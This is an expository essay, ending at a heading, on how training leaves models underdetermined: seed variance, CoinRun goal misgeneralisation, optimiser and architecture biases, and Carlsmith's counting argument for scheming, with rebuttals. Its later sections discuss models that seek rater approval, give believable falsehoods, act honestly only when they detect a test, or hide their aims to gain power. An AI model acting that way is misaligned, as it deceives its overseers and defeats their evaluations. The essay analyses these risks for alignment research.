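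Average accuracy was similar across seeds for each model size, except in two runs of the largest model where the prediction error suddenly jumped during training. The models agreed less on individual answers. On multiple-choice questions, their agreement ended at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5. κ is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If c is 25 per cent, as for questions with four equally popular answers, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62 per cent of the questions. Models this small get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing.

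Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined the same models in finer detail, using five seeds for each size. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The researchers compared the probabilities p and q that two models assign using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if the probabilities are identical. If p is 50 per cent for each of two words, and q is 90 per cent for one and 10 per cent for the other, the divergence is about 0.74 bits.

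Averaged over many contexts, the differences between seeds went through four phases.

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Nearly constant | Very little: all tokens are about equally probable |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context, in ways that differ between seeds |
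| From 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models | To make better use of earlier text |

The third phase is surprising because the models moved further from one another even though prediction error fell throughout training, which means they were all getting closer to the statistics of real text. Similarly, two hikers who set out together for a hut across a lake and walk round opposite shores get further apart at first, even as each gets closer to the hut.

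The larger models moved closer together again towards the end, but the smallest ones hardly did and finished about as far apart as they had started. Models with different seeds came to agree well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the models differed more at the end than before any training. This may be partly because rare words have few examples to constrain them. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only 4,662 tokens of English text, and they warn that the gradual increase in the size of the training steps at the start may have affected the early phases.

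Models with nearly the same test score can also differ in how strongly they rely on social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, five times, and adapted each version 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The researchers then used sentences in which clues other than gender settle the answer, and measured how much changing the pronoun's gender affected a model's confidence that it referred to, say, the doctor. Across the models, the correlation between this effect and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

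### Seeds in larger models

More recent studies show that size alone doesn't remove these differences. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training a 1.3-billion-parameter model eight times on 100 billion tokens of text. Accuracy on several standard tests varied greatly between runs, even when only the starting parameters changed. The models' error in predicting Wikipedia text was relatively stable.

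How much the random seed matters depends on what one measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether training on artificial data before ordinary text improves a language model. At 3 billion parameters, the effect had the same direction across all three seeds in each category of general tasks. On a grammar test, however, it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while the scores of models trained without the artificial data varied by 1.6 points. A researcher who trained only one pair of models could have reported that the method harms grammar or that it helps, depending on the seed.

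Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a much larger effect in speech recognition. They took a model with 2 billion parameters and trained it further on 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks, using six seeds. The word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings of many different speakers. The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

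All six runs began with identical parameters, so the seed could affect only dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, and the order of the recordings. Most of the variation remained when the researchers turned dropout off, so the order of the recordings seems to have been the main cause. Small differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations may also have contributed.

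The seed also affected how fairly the models treated different groups. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in the study, and that rate varied by 4.68 points between runs. For one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85 per cent of the variation and the degree of audio compression for only 8 per cent. For age and gender, compression mattered much more than the seed. A developer who trained the system once might therefore find a gap between ethnic groups whose size depended mainly on the seed.

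A version with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a spread of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs usually cover a narrower range than six, but this probably explains only part of the decrease. Doubling the training data to 960 hours by adding less clearly spoken recordings also reduced the variation, whereas increasing clear speech from 100 to 460 hours had raised it. This fits the simple equation, since adding examples in which x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are always equal doesn't help separate a from b.

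These models are still far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which are so expensive to train that developers can't easily repeat the training dozens of times. The results for smaller models don't show how much the larger systems would differ from one training run to the next.

### Rewards that favour the same behaviour

Training can also leave a system's goal undetermined. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. A reward function specifies how much reward the agent receives at each step.

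Suppose an agent starts in square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, and earns ten points for taking a coin in square 5. Doubling the reward doesn't change which routes are best. Adding one point for every step to the right and subtracting one for every step to the left doesn't change them either, because this adds four points to every route from square 1 to square 5, however often the agent turns back. Giving the ten points for reaching square 5, and nothing for the coin, also favours the same routes.

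Now put the agent in square 3 and the coin in square 1. The first three reward functions favour going left to take the coin, while the last favours going right. Doubling a reward resembles swapping units in a neural network, since it doesn't change the best behaviour in any situation. Whether the reward is for taking the coin or for reaching a place does matter, but only when the coin is somewhere else. Researchers face both kinds of ambiguity when they try to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, and putting the agent in new situations can resolve only the second.

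### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth ten points, the only source of points in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

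When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. If it had run into enemies or got stuck, its abilities would have failed to carry over instead. The problem wasn't in the reward function, which had always rewarded only reaching the coin and gave the agent low scores once the coin had moved.

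The agent did collect some coins, because a coin often lies on the way to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. An agent that ignored the coin would still have got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Placing it randomly in 2 per cent of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55 per cent of those levels, it loses only about 0.9 per cent of the total reward, yet this difference was enough to change what the agent learned. Placing the coin randomly more often helped further.

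An agent can learn to get coins anywhere in a level without seeing them everywhere in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level were enough. But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Placing the cheese at random in a region around the corner helped more as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

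Sometimes it isn't clear which behaviour counts as a mistake. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The original reward was equally compatible with finding lines and finding yellow things, so the agent misgeneralised only if its task was to find lines.

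An agent may also learn to pursue something that is only a means. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for opening them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

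Langosco and colleagues report that these behaviours were consistent across several random seeds. Retraining the CoinRun agent would therefore not have revealed that the data and reward left its goal open, although moving the coin did. Something that stayed the same between runs, presumably in the architecture or the optimiser, favoured running to the right.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Bayes' rule shows why watching the CoinRun agent in its training levels couldn't have revealed its goal. Let G<sub>1</sub> be the goal of getting the coin and G<sub>2</sub> the goal of reaching the end. After observing some behaviour b, the odds between them are

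P(G<sub>1</sub> | b) / P(G<sub>2</sub> | b) = [P(b | G<sub>1</sub>) / P(b | G<sub>2</sub>)] × [P(G<sub>1</sub>) / P(G<sub>2</sub>)].

While the coin is at the end, both goals make the same behaviour equally likely, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after a million levels. An observer can learn more from one level with the coin elsewhere. Suppose that an agent with the first goal would skip a misplaced coin 10 per cent of the time, and an agent with the second 90 per cent of the time. Seeing the agent skip one such coin multiplies the odds of the second goal against the first by nine, and seeing it skip two multiplies them by 81, if the two observations are independent.

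Langosco and colleagues used this kind of test to separate two further explanations. The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. They changed the wall so that the agent could walk through it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going, which supports the first explanation.

The researchers also examined the agent's two parts: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each situation will lead to and helps train the actor. The critic gave the highest values to situations in which the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Yet the actor went straight through that wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent may not have a single true goal.

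A system may also have no goal in any useful sense. To test for this, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid: that it was trying to reach some square, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. Their method correctly classified an agent that went to the wrong square as pursuing a goal, and one that got stuck as not pursuing one. The method requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which is easy to supply for the squares of a grid but much harder for a language model.

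Researchers now face the same problem with language models. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argued that several quite different sets of motives could fit a model's training equally well but lead to different behaviour in use. For example, a model that human raters reward for honest answers might learn to be honest, or it might learn to say whatever the raters will approve of. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the raters can check every answer, but the behaviour differs when the model can give a false answer that the raters would believe.

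Some researchers therefore construct cases in which two of a model's apparent principles conflict, such as honesty and kindness, and see which one prevails. Others study the model's internal calculations, as Langosco and colleagues did with the critic. A test with false but believable answers has a difficulty that moving the coin didn't, because a language model may recognise that it is being tested. If it has learned to seek approval and infers that someone will check its answer after all, it will answer honestly, just as an honest model would.

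## What do architecture and optimiser settle that the objective does not?

The CoinRun agents ran to the right-hand end of the level with several seeds, although looking for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training. When two models both satisfy an objective perfectly, the objective doesn't determine which one training produces. The architecture can determine this if it is able to express only one of them, and the optimiser can because it has to stop at a particular model.

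### Functions that a model can't express

Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear model computes f = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b and outputs 1 if f is above zero. For exclusive-or, f must be above zero at (1,0) and (0,1), so the sum of those two values, w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b, must be positive. But f must also be zero or less at (0,0) and (1,1), where its two values have the same sum. No weights meet both requirements, so more data or longer training can't help. Of the 16 possible rules for two inputs of 0 or 1, a linear model can compute all except exclusive-or and its opposite.

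One extra layer removes this limit. A network with two units in its middle layer can compute max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − 2 max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1), which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have a different restriction. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the next pixel in the row. For the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, the output is 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, which marks the edge where dark turns to light. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 5, 0, 0. If a later step keeps only the largest value, the result is 5 in both cases. Training could not make this model respond to an edge on the left and ignore the same edge on the right.

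Sharing weights also reduces their number. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use a small network whose first layer has six filters of 3 by 3 pixels, 54 weights in all. If that layer had a separate weight between every pixel of the 28 by 28 image and every output, it would need about 3.7 million. But a later layer in their network has separate weights for each position, so the network can still learn to treat the left and right of an image differently.

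### What fixed-depth transformers can compute

Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer. It passes text through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every token can draw on information from earlier tokens. A transformer can process all the tokens at once, but it performs only as many consecutive steps as it has layers, however long the text is.

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision, and answers immediately after reading its input, it can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power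 of the input's length.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists a long series of swaps between cups. The ball is easy to find by following the swaps in order. Most experts believe that no TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody knows whether TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit on transformers is less certain than the limit on linear models because it depends on a conjecture about which problems lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>.

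It also concerns inputs of unlimited length. For lists of up to, say, 1,000 swaps, a large enough transformer could find the ball in a single pass. But widening the layers is an inefficient way to handle longer lists. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a fixed-depth transformer would probably have to grow in width faster than any power of the input's length to get beyond TC<sup>0</sup>, whereas letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the length is probably enough.

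A language model can also write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). If it writes down where the ball is after each swap, the next step requires only the last position and the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps, and later work collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta tightened one of the limits.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
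|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About n | Also any problem that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as the five cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last three rows apply to slightly idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. All these results concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, and don't guarantee that training will find them.

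### Gradient descent on a single equation

When many parameter settings fit the data, the path the optimiser takes determines which one training produces. Suppose a model multiplies its first input by a parameter x and its second by a parameter y, then adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 5. The model fits this example perfectly whenever x + 2y = 5, so every point on that line is a solution.

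The squared error is (x + 2y − 5)². Its gradient is 2(x + 2y − 5) for x and 4(x + 2y − 5) for y, so each step of gradient descent changes y by twice as much as x. From (0, 0), gradient descent can reach only points of the form (c, 2c). The error is zero when c + 4c = 5, so c = 1 and the final parameters are (1, 2). From (3, 0), it can reach only points of the form (3 + c, 2c). The error is then zero when 3 + 5c = 5, so c = 0.4 and the final parameters are (3.4, 0.8).

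Step size affects how quickly a run converges but not where it ends, provided the steps are small enough for it to converge. If each step is 0.05 times the gradient, the first run goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining distance each time. Every step is at right angles to the line of solutions, so the final point is the solution closest to the start.

A different update rule ends at different parameter values. For example, the rule could change both parameters by the same amount at each step, using only the signs of the gradients, or change only the parameter with the larger gradient.

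| Rule for each step | Start | End | Prediction for the inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| In proportion to the gradient | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Both parameters by the same amount | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Only the parameter with the larger gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

All four models fit the training example perfectly and predict 10 for the inputs 2 and 4. Their predictions for the inputs 1 and 0 range from 0 to 3.4, and nothing in the data or the objective favours any of them.

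The result for ordinary gradient descent holds for any linear model with a perfect fit. Let w be the list of parameters, and let Aw = b be the condition that the model fits every training example, with one row of A for each example. The gradient of the squared error is 2A<sup>T</sup>(Aw − b), which is a weighted sum of the rows of A. The movement from the starting point w<sub>0</sub> to the final point is therefore also a weighted sum of the rows. Any other solution differs from the final point by some v with Av = 0, so v is at right angles to every row and therefore to the movement. By Pythagoras' theorem, the other solution is further from w<sub>0</sub>. If all the parameters start at zero, gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared parameters.

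### How far this extends to deep networks

A similar result holds for linear models that sort inputs into two classes. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual objective gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Pakman and colleagues credit this result to Soudry and others in 2018.

The proof fails for deep networks, because the gradient no longer stays within a fixed set of directions. One example is the model y = abx, with data that require ab = 6. The gradient of (ab − 6)² with respect to (a, b) is 2(ab − 6)(b, a), so its direction changes as a and b change. If the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant, so gradient descent from (1, 0) ends at about (2.55, 2.35). The solution closest to (1, 0) is about (2.74, 2.19). Gradient descent from (0, 0) never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

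This model makes the same predictions whichever pair gradient descent finds, but in a network with many inputs and outputs the choice often affects the predictions. In extremely wide networks with suitable scaling, the parameters move so little that the output changes almost linearly with them, and the closest-solution result holds approximately. In ordinary networks the parameters move further, so the result may not hold. According to Pakman and colleagues, Arora and others argued in 2019 that no explicit penalty, such as one on parameter size, can fully capture the effect of gradient-based training. The minimum-norm result proves that an optimiser can settle what the objective leaves open, but it doesn't identify the solution a deep network will reach.

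### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that an architecture that usually generalises well still allows functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network that normally learned to classify the photographs well fitted the random labels perfectly, with the same optimiser settings. Its error rate on new photographs was 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

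Suppose a network can fit almost any assignment of ten labels to 50,001 photographs. It can then fit the correct labels for the first 50,000 together with any of the ten labels for the last. The architecture's expressive capacity and the 50,000 correct examples therefore do not rule out any label for the last photograph.

The optimiser didn't change between the two experiments either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, concludes that proving an optimiser reaches zero training error may reveal nothing about performance on new data, since it reaches zero error even when there is nothing to learn. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about architecture. These networks generalise well on natural data even though the set of functions they can learn is not simple.

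The experiment rules out a hard constraint as the explanation. It is compatible with a soft constraint, in which a network can express nearly every function but is far more likely to learn some than others.

### Random parameters and simple functions

A small example shows how such a bias can arise. In the linear model for two yes-or-no inputs, let w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and b each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 12 make the model output 0 for every input, and four make it always output 1. The other 11 settings each produce a different rule. If the settings are chosen at random, the model has a 16 in 27 chance of giving the same output for every input, although only two of the 13 rules it can express do so.

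*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. In 100 million random draws of the network's parameters, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

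They couldn't change the strength of this bias much, so the network might have generalised because of some other property. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to vary the bias. They used a ten-layer network for the same seven inputs, with a type of unit that weakens the bias when the random parameters come from a wider distribution. They measured a function's complexity K by estimating the length of the shortest description of the list of its 128 outputs.

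About 2<sup>K</sup> functions have complexity K, so a function picked at random would almost always be very complex. With the narrower distribution of parameters, the network expressed each function of complexity K with a probability roughly proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>. A function of complexity 20 is then about 2<sup>80</sup> times as probable as one of complexity 100, but there are about 2<sup>80</sup> times as many functions of complexity 100. These effects cancel, so each level of complexity was about equally likely.

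With a distribution eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. But there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always expressed one of them.

The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any 64 training examples, and picking one at random does no better on the test than tossing a coin. When the target function was simple, the version with the strong bias made far fewer mistakes than the one with the weak bias, and often learned a function even simpler than the target. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Averaged over every possible target, no learning method does better than any other, so a bias towards simplicity helps only because real data tend to have simple patterns.

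Changing the initial parameters also changes the optimiser's route, which could have caused the difference. To check, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict which functions training would find, based only on how often random parameters express each level of complexity and how well functions at that level fit the data. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also generalised worse as the researchers widened the distribution of initial parameters, but these networks were too large for the same calculation.

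### Would random guessing work as well?

These results suggest that the map from parameters to functions largely determines which of the functions that fit the training data a network learns. If so, gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find a fit, and a much slower method should generalise about as well. One test is to draw random parameters until a network fits the training data, a procedure called guess and check.

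Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that parameter settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up much more space than those that fit it and generalise poorly. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the earlier result to details of how Chiang's group set up the comparison. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

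Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples from two classes. If guesses were no better than chance, fitting 32 such labels would take about four billion draws, and fitting 600 labels from ten classes would take 10<sup>600</sup>. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes without guessing, using a method from molecular physics on much larger training sets. Their results mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

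Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They restricted each of about 76,000 parameters in a network to −1 or 1, and used a random walk to estimate how many possible settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk is biased towards combinations it has rarely visited, so it reaches settings that random guessing would practically never find. They tried 30, 300 and 600 training images, with three architectures and two image datasets. Gradient descent's advantage over a typical random fit generally shrank as the number of training images grew.

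A calculation along the lines of *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) helps explain this. Suppose random parameters express the correct function with probability p. A function that is wrong on at least 5 per cent of inputs fits m independent examples with probability at most 0.95<sup>m</sup>. On average, such functions therefore account for at most 0.95<sup>m</sup>/p of the random parameter settings that fit the examples. If p is one in a million, 400 examples reduce this share to about 0.1 per cent, but with 200 examples the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A simple target has a larger p, so it needs fewer examples.

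*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that fill in a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The true table has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. For example, if a table of rank one has 1, 2 as its first row and its second row starts with 2, the missing number must be 4. The networks can produce any table, so their architecture doesn't force the rank to be low.

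They proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers become wider, until it does no better than parameters drawn without looking at the data. In a very wide network, the entries of a random table are nearly independent, so matching some of them gives almost no information about the others. Adding layers improves guess and check, at least when the network is linear and its parameters are suitably scaled. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, and the guesses that fit eventually generalise perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

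So neither side is right in general. The bias in the map can be enough for a network to generalise, but the theorem about width proves that it sometimes isn't, and the rest of the bias then has to come from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks with so many parameters generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from further biases introduced by the optimiser. Nobody can test this by guess and check, because drawing random parameters until a large language model fits its training text is infeasible.

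### Do separately trained networks become alike?

If architecture, optimiser and data together favour certain solutions, separate training runs might produce similar internal structure. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation. To compare two networks, researchers can give both the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have them in the other.

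Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging in how they represent data. As vision and language models get larger, the distances between a vision model's representations of pictures become more like the distances between a language model's representations of the matching descriptions. They hypothesise that all these models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

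Some of this similarity may come from the way researchers measure it. They often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two ten-layer networks have 100 pairs to compare, while two 100-layer networks have 10,000. If the scores were independent and purely due to chance, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Larger models would then seem more alike even if they had nothing in common.

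*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for such effects by measuring how much similarity remained when the inputs were shuffled, so that each input to one network was paired with an unrelated input to the other. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction similarity largely stopped growing with network size on measures that compare whole sets of representations, but it still grew on measures that compare only which inputs are close neighbours. For example, larger networks are more alike in placing a cat closer to a dog than to a car, but not in how much closer they place it.

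That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can by itself remove the growth in overall similarity, so whether models converge globally remains open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations instead of a common picture of the world.

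*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match. Models with random parameters scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Shared architecture can therefore produce a high score before any learning, so a high score alone is weak evidence of convergence. The lower score after training doesn't rule out convergence, since trained models may share structure that random ones lack.

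Comparing seeds avoids some of these problems because the architecture and data stay the same. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with four seeds. It had three million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. For many tokens in context, they measured whether changes to a head that made the model worse overall also made that token less likely. They then reduced the resulting 16 numbers per token to a two-dimensional map.

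The four maps were very similar. Word endings, numbers and spaces tended to appear in the same regions, and each model developed heads that continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". But different heads did this in different models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overall organisation results to some degree from the architecture and the data, while the role of each head is contingent.

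Part of that contingency is only in how the heads are numbered. Heads in the same layer can swap places without changing the output, so there is no reason for the third head in one model to match the third head in another. The overall similarity is more informative, but it comes from four runs of a tiny model. All four runs also used the same tokeniser, which partly explains why spaces were so prominent in the maps.

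Similar structure doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the models agreed most in the layers that process the input but still reasoned differently. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Even models with identical representations can behave differently. Suppose two models represent the object and the background identically in the earlier photographs of birds and cars, but the last layer of one uses only the object and the last layer of the other uses only the background. They will label a bird in a street differently, although a comparison of their representations would give a perfect score for that photograph.

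## Does counting the possible solutions tell us what training will produce?

If training can end at many different models, one might predict the result by asking which kind of model is most common. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an argument of this form about schemers, which are models that hide their aims and do well in training because they expect this to help them or other AI systems gain power later.

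Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher, puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model somewhat more capable than a human. He assumes the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has had standard training on long, realistic tasks. A counting argument accounts for a substantial part of his estimate.

### Four kinds of successful model

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. Four kinds of model would earn a high reward.

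| Kind of model | What it wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the intended goal | Gold coins in this episode | It wants them |
| Has a close substitute | Round gold things in this episode | In training, these are always coins |
| Seeks reward | A high reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness | Doing well helps it gain power |

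The first three kinds need fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, provided that doing well in training is a good way to gain power. It might not be, for example if further training would change the model's goal anyway. If it is, far more of the goals that earn a high reward belong to schemers than to the other three kinds together. Other things being equal, training should then produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

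Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The strict argument allows for this kind of selection by counting only the models that earn a high reward. But it then assumes that all of those models are equally likely, which Carlsmith doubts. He also accepts that there may be infinitely many possible goals, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count.

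Carlsmith compares the problem with guessing where Bob ate on Saturday. Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 91 per cent if every restaurant gets equal weight, but 33 per cent if every cuisine does. Both figures are misleading if Bob loves Mexican food.

Dividing the probability equally among the four kinds of model in the table would give scheming 25 per cent, but splitting schemers into two kinds would raise that to 40 per cent. Carlsmith also estimates 25 per cent, though he didn't derive it this way.

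He therefore gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this version is "not especially principled". It is harder to refute than the strict version because it gives no number, but it is also less informative.

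### A network that learns to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published by AI Optimists in 2024. They argue that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits.

There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. A function gives one answer to each problem, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions. The network's training data contained 992 problems. Fixing those answers still leaves 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> functions, a number with about 430 million digits.

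A function picked at random from these has a one in 19,999 chance of being right on each new problem. On average, it would answer about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million correctly. Only about one function in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> would get more than half of them right. If training picked functions this way, no network would learn to add, but networks trained on these problems do generalise to new ones.

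The networks can express functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to express them doesn't explain the networks' success. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of data while still fitting the training data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary gradient descent produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent. The bad networks usually had parameters quite close to those of good ones.

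The parody refutes the assumption that training gives equal weight to every function that fits the data, so a strict counting argument that relies on this assumption fails. But the parody doesn't rule out other ways of weighting the functions, and some counts do predict well. For example, counting the possible sequences correctly predicts that a long run of fair coin tosses will usually have about half heads.

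Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails too, because a network could also overfit in many ways. Carlsmith replies that before anyone had seen the evidence, it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight. Many experts did, and a popular textbook from 2006 warned that a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through every data point and still predict new ones terribly.

He extends the story of Bob. The town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob went golfing. Anyone who used these counts to guess how he spent his free time was misled, but we can infer little from that about where he ate.

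That reply gives the hazy argument slightly too much credit. Counting solutions has already failed badly for neural networks, so we should trust it less when someone applies it to them again. But Carlsmith is right that a schemer can generalise well. It can pursue the same goal in training and afterwards, and it may understand new situations perfectly. To use the success of neural networks as evidence against scheming, one would have to identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it.

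### Counting programs instead of functions

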